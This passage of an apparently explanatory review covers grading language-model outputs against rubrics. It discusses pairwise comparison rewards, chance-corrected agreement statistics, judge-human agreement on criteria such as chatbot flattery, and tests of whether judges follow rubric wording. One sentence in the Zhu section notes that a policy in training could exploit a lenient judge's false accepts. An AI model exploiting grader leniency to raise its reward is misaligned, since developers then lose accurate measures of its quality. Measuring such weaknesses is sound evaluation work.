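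Stated importance weights did not reliably improve rankings. PointRubric gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, these weights improved the ranking in four, made no difference in two and worsened it in four, even though the correct ranking in this test used the same weights. A judge's high confidence about soft criteria can cancel out the extra weight on hard ones. Weights fitted to labelled examples improved the ranking in nine of the ten combinations.

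Limiting extreme scores makes the sum more accurate, but it doesn't show that summing is the right way to combine verdicts. In the main tests, the best answer is by definition the one that meets the most criteria, so the scenic answer about the sky would rank above the technical one.

### Comparing two answers one criterion at a time

A judge can also choose the better of two answers on each criterion, without scoring either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in training. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion. An answer's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with three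 criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The researchers argue that a holistic comparison dilutes each criterion. Suppose a judge asked for the better answer overall gives each of K criteria a weight of 1/K. A difference in originality, for example, then affects the judge's choice at only 1/K of its size, mixed with differences in plot, style and the other criteria. If neither answer is almost certain to be chosen, a holistic comparison gives about 1/K² as much information about originality as a direct comparison would. That is about 1/25 with five criteria and about 1/169 with 13.

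This is a good reason to ask separately about a criterion that matters in itself, but a weaker one if the aim is to measure average quality across the whole rubric. Under the same assumptions, five separate comparisons give five times as much information about that average as one holistic comparison, but they also take five calls. The argument also assumes that overall quality is a weighted sum of the criteria. A holistic judge could notice that a missing diagnosis makes the rest of an answer worthless, which may be why one overall score did so well in the medical experiment.

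Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of short stories, with one story in each pair from Qwen3-4B trained with the method and the other from the original model. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5 percent of the time. Further tests on a fiction benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, measured the effects of the method's parts separately.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the original model |
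|---|---|
| Absolute scores, whole rubric | 57.5% |
| Absolute scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% |
| Paired comparisons, whole rubric | 69.6% |
| Paired comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing answers in pairs, and gradually adding criteria contributed less. On HealthBench the pattern was reversed. Scoring each answer on its own with gradually added criteria improved the original model's score by 13.4 percent, and the full method improved it by 14.6 percent. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparisons help less there because medical criteria are easier to verify. A judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing another answer, but a criterion like "clear plot structure" is easier to judge side by side.

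Comparing every pair of answers takes many judgments. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so a rubric with all 13 criteria in use needs 364 comparisons per prompt. Win rates also don't measure absolute quality. If all eight explanations of why the sky is blue omit scattering, the judge still has to prefer some of them on that criterion, and the average reward is still one half.

Comparisons also don't prevent strong results on some criteria from making up for failure on another, because the final reward is still a weighted sum, now of win rates. With the blue-sky weights, an answer that loses every comparison on the cause but wins all the others would still score 0.6.

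## How is the reliability of grading measured?

Whatever rule combines the verdicts, the grader's errors carry over into the score. Developers measure these errors in several ways, and the results answer four different questions:

1. Does the grader repeat itself? A developer can run a judge again on the same answers with the same settings. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calls this self-reliability, and points out that existing benchmarks have no such data for human annotators.
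2. Do different graders agree with each other?
3. Do judges agree with people?
4. Is the score right? To find out, someone needs answers for which the correct verdicts, or *gold labels*, are known.

Two judges that mark every criterion as met would give the same grades every time and always agree with each other, but both would be wrong about every criterion that an answer fails. Judges can also agree more with each other without agreeing more with people, as Han and Kim found when they reworded a rubric for news summaries.

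### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest statistic for measuring grading reliability is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict.

| | Second grader: met | Second grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: met | 85 | 5 |
| First grader: not met | 5 | 5 |

They agree 90 percent of the time. But each says "met" 90 times out of 100, so they would often agree even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders achieved:

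kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If the graders had agreed on "met" 45 times and on "not met" 45 times, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80. On a widely used scale, 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.80 is "substantial", although raw agreement is 90 percent in both cases.

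Kappa can therefore be very low when nearly every answer meets a criterion. *Autorubric* reports that 93.1 percent of answers met one chemistry criterion, on which the judge's accuracy was high but kappa was about 0. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, two annotators gave the same score for the form of a summary 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point, but their kappa was −0.11.

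Critics consider this a fault in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* summarises two objections. Graders may often say "met" because they correctly see that most answers meet the criterion, yet the formula treats that agreement as chance. The formula also assumes that graders always guess, which is unrealistic. However, a set with hardly any failing answers contains little evidence that a grader can spot a failure. A low kappa on such a set doesn't prove that the grading is poor, but the developer should add failing answers and test again.

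Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders, and it can handle missing verdicts:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the example above, alpha is 0.447, slightly higher than kappa because of a correction for small samples. On a scale with several points, alpha can also give larger disagreements more weight, so a 1 against a 5 lowers it more than a 4 against a 5. Han and Kim used this weighted version for ratings on three- and five-point scales. They decided beforehand to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

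### Why a correlation hides severity

A correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while rank correlations, such as Spearman's and Kendall's tau, use only their order. Suppose grader A scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and grader B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. All three correlations are 1, but the graders never give the same score, and kappa is −0.23. If the pass mark is 4, A passes two answers and B passes one.

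B is simply more severe. This doesn't matter if B scores all the answers and the scores are used only to rank them. The difference also cancels out in training methods that subtract the average reward for a prompt, provided the same grader scores every answer. It matters when there is a fixed pass mark or when different graders score different answers. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, therefore reports both correlations and the average size of the gap between judge and human scores. It also reports a kappa for the pass-or-fail decision, since a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement at the threshold.

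The *intraclass correlation* can include severity. It divides the variance in the scores into a part due to real differences between answers, a part due to differences in severity between graders, and a remainder:

intraclass correlation = answer variance / (answer variance + grader variance + remaining variance)

For graders A and B, the estimated variances are 1.67, 0.5 and 0, so the result is 0.77. A version that measures consistency leaves out the grader variance and gives 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic bias.

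A reader also needs to know which version of the intraclass correlation a study used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients, counts ten versions. Of the 29 studies in the review with continuous scores, 18 used an ordinary correlation instead, and none that used the intraclass correlation reported the version.

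### When the answers are nearly equal

An intraclass correlation can fall even when the graders disagree no more than before. In the table, two graders score four varied answers and then four similar ones. They differ by one point on every answer, and neither is harsher on average.

| | Varied answers | Similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A's scores | 1, 5, 5, 9 | 4, 6, 5, 7 |
| Grader B's scores | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5, 5, 6, 6 |
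| Answer variance | 8.00 | 0.33 |
| Remaining variance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The disagreements haven't changed, but they are now large compared with the differences between answers. Pearson's correlation also falls, from 0.95 to 0.45. Statisticians call this the range effect. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* shows it in real data. People rated life with different degrees of cognitive impairment, and the intraclass correlations were lower for more severe impairment because the ratings varied less.

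The lower figure is still informative, since these two graders would struggle to rank the similar answers. Similar answers are common in rubric-based training, where the judge compares several answers from the same policy. A judge tested on answers from strong and weak models could have an excellent intraclass correlation and still be of little use in such training. A developer should test the judge on answers as similar as those it will have to grade, and report the typical disagreement in points, which doesn't depend on how varied the answers are.

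### Statistics that need no correct answers

Gold labels are expensive, so some evaluators use statistics from educational testing that don't require them. These statistics come from classical test theory, which treats each test score as a true score plus error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three of them and finds that none can isolate the judge's contribution. With one judge and one prompt, no variation in the data can be attributed to the judge alone, so the judge's errors can't be separated from differences between answers and between criteria.

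Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Because Zhu decided which claims went into each answer, the correct verdicts were known. When leaving a claim out, Zhu often put a misleading sentence on the same topic in its place. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present or absent. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.72 percent of the verdicts on those answers were wrong.

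The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether the criteria in a checklist rank answers consistently. For K criteria, it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

where p is the share of answers that meet a criterion. The other two statistics concern pass-or-fail decisions. The table shows what each gives with a pass mark of five claims, first for the judge's verdicts and then for the correct ones.

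| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual share of correct decisions | 0.928 | 1 |

A perfect grader would also have had a KR-20 of about 0.52, so that figure should not be taken as the judge's reliability. The match is partly a coincidence. The judge's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised its KR-20; random errors at the same rates would have given an average of 0.470. Zhu provides more general evidence with a simulation that kept the error rate at 4.72 percent and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68, again because of the range effect.

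The dependability index looks like a probability but is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer's result matches the one it would deserve on a wider set of claims, from which the checklist's ten claims are a sample. This is useful for evaluating the checklist, but it is little evidence of whether the judge applied the ten claims correctly.

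Zhu also criticises *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model isn't fit to be a judge. The study does test the judge by varying its prompt, but the reliability figure depends on the spread of the answers, so the same judge could pass on one set of answers and fail on another.

Zhu mainly advises reporting two error rates for each checklist criterion. The *false-accept rate* is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of met criteria it marks as unmet. Overall, this judge wrongly accepted 10.4 percent of claims that were absent from the answers and wrongly rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present. In one answer about refrigerators, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. An accuracy of 95 percent does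 not show this leniency, which a policy in training could exploit.

The breakdown by line also shows where to start fixing errors, since 5 of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. But each line applied to at most 14 answers, so the error rate for any single line is only a rough estimate.

The experiment used one judge, and the graded answers repeated the same sentences word for word, so real answers would probably produce more errors. If the unusable outputs count as wrong decisions, accuracy at the pass mark falls from 0.928 to 0.795.

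Zhu recommends that teams without gold labels reword the judge's instructions several times and measure how much the scores change, but has not yet run such a test on a real judge. Repeating the same prompt is not a substitute, because a judge that gives the same scores each time would look perfectly reliable no matter how many of them were wrong. In an earlier pilot, the judge gave each of 20 answers the same score on both runs.

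### Does a judge fall within the spread of human raters?

Human raters disagree with each other, so a judge can't be expected to match all of them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 54 language models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Three annotators and each model scored 1,994 answers for accuracy by comparing them with reference answers.

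A model first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 did. The Nvidia team added a second step because a severe judge could pass the first. In their illustration, a judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The second step averages the judge's kappa with each annotator and compares it with the kappas between annotators:

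z = (judge's average kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

A z between −1 and 1 counts as human-like. Of the 36 models, 23 fell in this range, 4 scored above it and 9 below.

The borderline classifications are unreliable. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is based on three numbers. If the human kappas were 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, a judge with 0.77 would get a z of −1.8 and fail. If they were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the same judge would get −0.4 and pass. In the published results, Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, even though Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753. The paper attributes this to the human average changing with the model being tested, but its formula uses only the human pairs, which should be the same for every model.

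The four models above the range agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues suggest that these models may be more reliable than individual people, or may miss subtleties that people disagree about for good reason. Their data don't show which is true. A judge that usually gives the majority's answer could get this result without being more accurate on difficult cases.

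### Statistics that repeat one another

Studies of LLM judges often report several agreement statistics. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that when the verdicts are yes or no, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, the usual form of Kendall's tau, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, so reporting more than one of them adds no independent support. With only two possible values, converting scores to ranks just relabels them. On scales with more than two values, the correlations can differ.

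Kappa also reflects whether the judge and the human say "met" equally often. It equals phi when they do and is closer to zero when they don't. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders, is almost identical to Krippendorff's alpha. With three judges, 100 verdicts each and a kappa of 0.6, the two differ by about 0.001.

None of these statistics distinguishes a strict judge from a lenient one. Suppose 10 of 100 answers meet a criterion, and a strict judge accepts 5 of them and rejects the rest. In another set of 100, 5 answers meet the criterion, and a lenient judge accepts those 5 and 5 that don't. Both judges have an accuracy of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.64, so telling them apart requires separate counts of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances.

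How researchers treat "cannot assess" verdicts also changes the result. In one worked example with 100 verdicts, kappa is 0.416 if researchers drop these cases, 0.394 if they count them as "not met", and 0.370 if they treat them as a third category. Dropping them measures performance only on the cases that both the judge and the human decided. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 systems and found that papers almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

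Researchers also have to choose between pooling all the verdicts and averaging agreement across criteria. If a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy, common criterion and 0.2 on a difficult, rare one, the average is 0.55, but the pooled figure is about 0.85 by the paper's estimate. Errors on the same answer are often related, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole answers, with all their verdicts, rather than individual verdicts.

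### What a report on a grader should contain

Much of this list comes from the recommendations of Zhu and of Rao and Callison-Burch:

- the type of verdict or scale, the number of questions and answers, and how much the answers vary in quality
- what the grader was compared with, and how well people agreed with each other on the same answers
- raw agreement and one statistic that corrects for chance, with its exact version
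- false-accept and false-reject rates for each criterion, with the counts behind them
- for numerical scores, the average difference from human scores as well as a correlation
- the number of missing, unreadable and "cannot assess" verdicts, and how the calculation treated them
- whether the figures pool all verdicts or average over criteria, with a confidence interval that allows for related errors
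- how much the scores change when the judge's instructions are reworded

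## Do stated criteria make grading more reliable?

Education researchers tested rubrics on people long before anyone tested them on language models. In 2007 Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics and concluded that they can make the scoring of open-ended work more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and come with sample answers or training for the raters. They didn't find that using a rubric is enough to make a grade valid.

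Those conditions make it hard to isolate the rubric's effect, because sample answers and training can increase agreement between raters even without a rubric, as discussing sample papers did in the 1960s. The Sparrow comparison is more controlled, since raters assessed the same conversations against specific rules and against one general rule, and agreed more about the specific rules. But the general rule was also written down, so this compared a precise standard with a vague one.

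Overall impressions can also shift for reasons outside the work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people used one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately or presented it as a better or worse model. Before starting, people who expected a better model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a worse one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. GPT-5 then scored the work people had produced against four written criteria per task, and these scores tracked the real model's ability regardless of the description. But people rated the experience of using a model, while GPT-5 rated finished work, so the study doesn't show that a rubric would have kept the description from influencing people's ratings.

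### An examination with official answers

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed parts of a rubric and measured the effect on the judges. Lin uses "rubric" for everything the examining board supplies, both the official answer and any criteria and levels. An expensive model extracts this material from the examination papers once, and cheaper models then do all the grading.

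The test used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from chemistry to Chinese composition. Two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort each, which produced six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each of the six model configurations then graded all eight sheets three times, for a total of 3,456 question scores. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99 percent of full marks.

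Differences between answers explained 95.6 percent of the variance in scores on the models' own sheets. Differences in the judges' overall severity explained 0.2 percent, and the remaining 4.3 percent came from particular judges scoring particular answers higher or lower than the other judges did. These shares were calculated from scores averaged over three rounds of grading, which hides some of each judge's inconsistency, but the intraclass correlation for a single round was still 0.922.

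More reasoning raised the average score of Luna's answers from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but more reasoning by a judge changed the average score it gave by at most 0.006. Six configurations of more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap judges. Using a panel didn't help much either. The average pair of cheap judges was as reliable as all six cheap judges together, although the worst pair's reliability was only 0.869, so a second judge mainly protects against a poor choice of the first.

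Lin also checked whether the judges favoured longer answers or answers from their own model family. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but Sonnet's answers earned the same average score as Luna's despite being more than twice as long. The judges therefore seem to have rewarded answers for covering more of what the question asked, which also takes more words. Neither model family favoured its own answers.

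The intraclass correlation was only 0.466 on the six questions with no published criteria, compared with at least 0.944 on the others. Most of this gap comes from the range effect, so it isn't strong evidence for criteria. Judges differed by 0.080 of full marks on a typical answer to these six questions, about the same as on the questions with detailed criteria (0.085 to 0.092), but the scores lay much closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.043 instead of 0.22 or more. Most of the six questions also asked for essays, which may be harder to tell apart under any standard.

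Lin took the twelve questions with the most detailed criteria and had the same judges grade the same answers again with less guidance, to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the question.

| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score | Spread between models' answers, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
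| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and much less consistent. One mathematics question and one civics question kept their full spread, presumably because a judge could work out the answer, but the spread fell to about a third on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because a judge without the answer has to solve the problem before it can grade. Without the official answer, Luna's scores differed from the original consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

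These results support the advice that a criterion should state the required content, as an official answer does for the whole question. They are weaker evidence that criteria add nothing. Where an official answer existed, Lin never gave the judges the criteria without it, so the experiment can't show how well the criteria could have replaced it. A criterion that requires a response to say that air scatters blue light more than red contains the same fact as the official answer, so a judge that has one may not need the other.

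The comparison also depends on few questions, because the models' scores differed noticeably on only five of the twelve. The judges graded each answer once under each condition. Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the board publishes no official answer, so the first step already left the judges with no grading material. The essay scores stayed within 0.04 of each other whatever the judges received. The models may have written equally good essays, or the judges may be unable to tell good prose from mediocre prose.

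No human examiner graded the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the scores the judges agreed on were correct. Blank and perfect answer sheets are easy to grade. Many of the tasks developers want to grade, such as writing a short story or advising a worried parent, also have no official answer to give the judges.

### More consensus among judges, but not with people

Han and Kim did compare judges with people. In their experiment, clearer clauses raised agreement among judges but did not detectably raise the judges' agreement with experts. This result is more credible than most in this area because they fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests in a version-controlled plan before collecting any scores for the main comparison, although they did not register the plan with an outside registry.

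The annotation guidelines of the three datasets totaled 75 clauses. Five judges from three companies gave verdicts on each clause for a small development set, and the researchers calculated how often pairs of judges disagreed. The editor, Claude Opus 5.5, then saw the answers that had divided the judges, along with the judges' reasons. It rewrote up to five contested clauses for each quality, but never more than half of them.

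A rewritten clause might raise agreement just because it is longer or comes with examples. To control for this, the same editor also rewrote an equal number of clauses drawn at random from the rest, 23 in each version. The comparison took 129,770 requests to the judges. The table shows the effect of rewriting the contested clauses, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Only the first two columns of results can be compared across rows, because the measure of agreement with people differs between datasets.

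| Dataset | Agreement among judges, against the original rubric (alpha) | Agreement among judges, against random rewrites (alpha) | Agreement with people, against the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
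| USR (general dialogue) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On the summaries, choosing the contested clauses clearly mattered, because random rewrites produced almost none of the gain in consensus. Yet the random rewrites ended up closer to human scores than the targeted ones on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. The interval for each difference includes zero, so the differences may be chance, but they provide no evidence that increasing consensus also improves accuracy. The apparent loss of accuracy on the medical conversations is also uncertain, because it is no longer significant after a correction for the nine planned tests.

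With the clarified rubric, the judges moved towards a common reading of the clauses, but some of them applied it less consistently. When they graded the same summaries several times, GPT-6 Luna changed its score between runs 24.6 percent of the time with the original rubric and 21.4 percent with the clarified one, while Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from 8.6 to 11.3 percent.

The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have favoured readings those judges already shared. The medical result is also a weak test, because the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria and these applied to 15 percent of the items. The researchers didn't test whether the effects on human agreement were small enough to ignore, and on the summaries the interval includes a gain of about 0.02.

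Han and Kim describe a 2026 method, CalibratedRubric, that also uses agreement among judges to estimate how measurable each rubric item is, but discards the least measurable items instead of rewriting them. Discarding items raised agreement with human labels on the JudgmentBench dataset.

A little arithmetic suggests why dropping an item can succeed where rewriting it fails. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an answer, exactly one of them matches the human verdict. So if they disagree on a share *d* of the answers,

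highest possible average agreement with the human = 1 − d/2

If judges disagree on 40 percent of answers under a criterion, they can match the human at most 80 percent of the time on average. Dropping the criterion removes verdicts that were bound to include many errors. Rewriting it so that the judges agree more often raises the limit, but they may agree on the wrong reading.

If a developer drops a criterion because judges disagree about it, the rubric no longer measures what that criterion was meant to measure. Suppose judges keep disagreeing about whether an explanation of why the sky is blue uses something a child can see or try. Dropping that criterion would improve agreement, but explanations would no longer lose points for being tedious. A developer should therefore check what would go unmeasured before dropping a contested criterion.

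### When physicians disagree

The same limit applies when human raters disagree. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, includes physicians' verdicts on whether responses met particular criteria, so that researchers can test a grader against them. Han and Kim used 1,000 of these cases. The criteria are specific. For example, under the second step of the criterion on follow-up questions, a response fails if it tells the user what further information would help.

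Even so, the five judges' alpha was only 0.375 with the original criteria. Their majority verdict reached a macro F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's own grading prompt did worse with the same judges, at 0.619, even though judges using it must write an explanation before giving a verdict. That comparison was exploratory, and the prompt may suit OpenAI's chosen grader better than these five models.

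Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the physicians. Of the 799 cases in the main evaluation, about 145 (18 percent) dropped out of the comparison, nearly all of them apparently because the physicians split evenly between yes and no. That figure doesn't include cases where a minority dissented. If two physicians disagree on 18 percent of cases, no judge can match them more than 91 percent of the time on average. Excluding the ties keeps them from lowering the score, but it also removes many of the hardest cases, so 0.681 probably overstates how well the judges do.

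*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses this disagreement, and Han and Kim cite it as evidence that physicians' limited agreement restricts what any judge can achieve on the benchmark. The medical training experiment with ProRubric is consistent with this, since its judge agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did. A judge that falls short of perfect agreement on medical criteria may therefore be close to the best result available. Checking this requires the human agreement rate on the same criteria.

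### Agreement by kind of criterion

Three recent studies report how often judges gave the same verdict as people on individual criteria. None of them tested grading without criteria, so they show how reliable grading is with a rubric but not how much the rubric improved it.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as human companions. Its rubrics cover nine kinds of behaviour, such as claiming a personal life or keeping a conversation going for its own sake. For each kind, two people and three judges assessed the same 20 responses with the same rubric text.

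For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had legal experts write 12,337 criteria for questions about Chinese law. Each criterion had to cover one requirement, have a yes-or-no answer, and make sense without outside material. Three experts then compared their own verdicts with those of the judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a sample of 50 questions.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B as a judge of solutions to mathematics problems. A typical criterion required the solution to correctly expand a product into a stated formula. Two of the researchers supplied the human verdicts on 664 criteria.

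The table gives the percentage of matching verdicts, with kappa in brackets. For the chatbot criteria, the judge is Claude Opus 4.6, and the last column gives the limit calculated from the two people's disagreement using the formula above.

| Kind of criterion | People with each other | Judge with people | Highest possible for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot invents personal details | 95.0% (0.90) | 97.5% (0.95) | 97.5% |
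| Chatbot expresses emotions | 85.0% (0.68) | 92.5% (0.84) | 92.5% |
| Chatbot imitates human speech habits | 75.0% (0.47) | 82.5% (0.65) | 87.5% |
| Chatbot includes itself in a human "we" | 95.0% (0.90) | 87.5% (0.75) | 97.5% |
| Chatbot fails to disclose that it is an AI | 80.0% (0.59) | 80.0% (0.59) | 90.0% |
| Chatbot tries to prolong the conversation | 95.0% (0.90) | 82.5% (0.66) | 97.5% |
| Chatbot offers itself in place of human company | 85.0% (0.63) | 77.5% (0.53) | 92.5% |
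| Chatbot defers to doubtful claims | 80.0% (0.57) | 70.0% (0.42) | 90.0% |
| Chatbot flatters the user | 90.0% (0.76) | 70.0% (0.44) | 95.0% |
| All chatbot criteria | 86.7% (0.73) | 82.2% (0.65) | 93.3% |
| Legal content, Chen and colleagues | not reported | 79.4% (0.59) | – |
| Mathematical steps, Xie and colleagues | not reported | 89.3% (0.76) | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 matched people as often as any judge could on invented personal details and expressions of emotion. For both, the grader mostly has to find something in the response, such as a claim to have a sister or to feel sad. The model matched people least often on deference and flattery, at 70 percent each, and flattery fell furthest below the highest possible figure. To judge flattery, the grader has to decide whether praise goes beyond what the user's message deserves. The other two judges each matched people 65 percent of the time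 on flattery.

People agreed on 18 of the 20 responses when applying that criterion. They had the same written instructions as the judges, so their agreement must have come partly from something the instructions left out, such as a shared sense of when a compliment is too much. This limits what a written criterion can achieve by itself, since two people may apply it consistently because they fill its gaps in the same way, while a judge fills them differently.

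Agreement on human speech habits was low for another reason, because the two people agreed with each other only 75 percent of the time, less often than the judge agreed with them. A better judge could gain at most five points there, so the criterion should be repaired first.

An overall agreement rate hides these differences. In an earlier test across all nine kinds of behaviour, Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 86.7 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time. A developer who saw only those two rates might trust the model to judge flattery.

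The figures for single rows are rough. With 20 responses, one changed verdict moves the human figure by five points, and agreement on 18 of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 68 to 99 percent. Agreement also depends on the judge. On attempts to prolong the conversation, GPT-5.4 matched people 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage because the team had revised the rubrics until its verdicts matched their own reading. Wording that works for one judge may need retesting before a different judge uses it.

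The legal criteria followed most of the usual rules for good criteria, but the legal judge agreed with experts less often than the mathematics judge agreed with researchers. The subject may not explain the gap, because the studies also differed in their judges, their annotators and the share of criteria met. The legal study also doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other, so the judge's 79.4 percent agreement with them could be close to the highest achievable rate or well below it. The mathematics judge repeated its verdict 98.3 percent of the time when it regraded the same solutions. Its disagreements with people were therefore mostly stable, and averaging several runs would not remove most of them.

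Whether 80 percent is good enough depends on what the scores are for. In the legal study, the judge put 90 percent of pairs of models in the same order as the experts. Any two of the three judges of chatbot behaviour gave the same individual verdict only 74 to 86 percent of the time, but the three ranked 29 model configurations almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96. When a model's score combines thousands of verdicts on single criteria, the errors partly cancel, provided they don't favour one model over another. But a single answer may be graded on only a dozen criteria, so a judge that ranks models well can still pick the worse of two similar answers.

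## Do learned graders follow the written criteria?

A judge can agree with people most of the time and still score by something other than the criteria. It might reward fluent writing and still agree with people because fluent answers usually meet the criteria too. Since agreement rates won't reveal this, researchers change one thing in the prompt and check whether the score responds as it should. Renumbering the levels of the scale shouldn't change which level the judge picks, but replacing a good answer with a bad one should.

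### Renumbering the levels

If a rubric defines 5 as excellent and 1 as poor, an equivalent rubric can define 1 as excellent and 5 as poor. A judge that follows the descriptions will give the same excellent answer a 5 under the first rubric and a 1 under the second. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges this way on five benchmarks. The researchers kept the text of every level, reversed the numbers, and then converted the scores back, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each score from 6.

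Judges also contradict themselves when nothing has changed, so the researchers ran the original rubric twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between two original runs − agreement between original and reversed runs

On news summaries, Google's Gemma 4 31B repeated its own score 97.7 percent of the time but gave the same grade on the reversed scale only 80.8 percent of the time, a deficit of 0.169. GPT-5.4 gave the same grade on the reversed scale about as often, 81.9 percent of the time, but it repeated its own score only 86.2 percent of the time, so its deficit was 0.042. The deficit exceeded 0.02, the researchers' allowance for noise, in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

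GPT-4o-mini gave consistently different grades for the same level descriptions when the scale was reversed. If the reversed scale had merely confused the judge, its scores should have been erratic. On a subset of the summaries, however, two reversed runs agreed 86.6 percent of the time, close to the 90.2 percent for two original runs. Agreement between original and reversed runs was only 65.0 percent.

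The practical damage is harder to estimate, since a habit of treating high numbers as good does less harm on an ordinary scale, where high numbers are good. On BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with a rubric for each task, five of the seven judges ranked the competing systems identically whether high or low numbers meant better, but GPT-4o-mini's two rankings had a correlation of only 0.286. The test also covers only numbered scales, so it doesn't show how judges handle yes-or-no criteria.

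On the summaries, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency with the source article and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against a text. But safety was the second most affected quality on BiGGen-Bench, even though the safety criteria are fairly explicit.

### An irrelevant earlier mark

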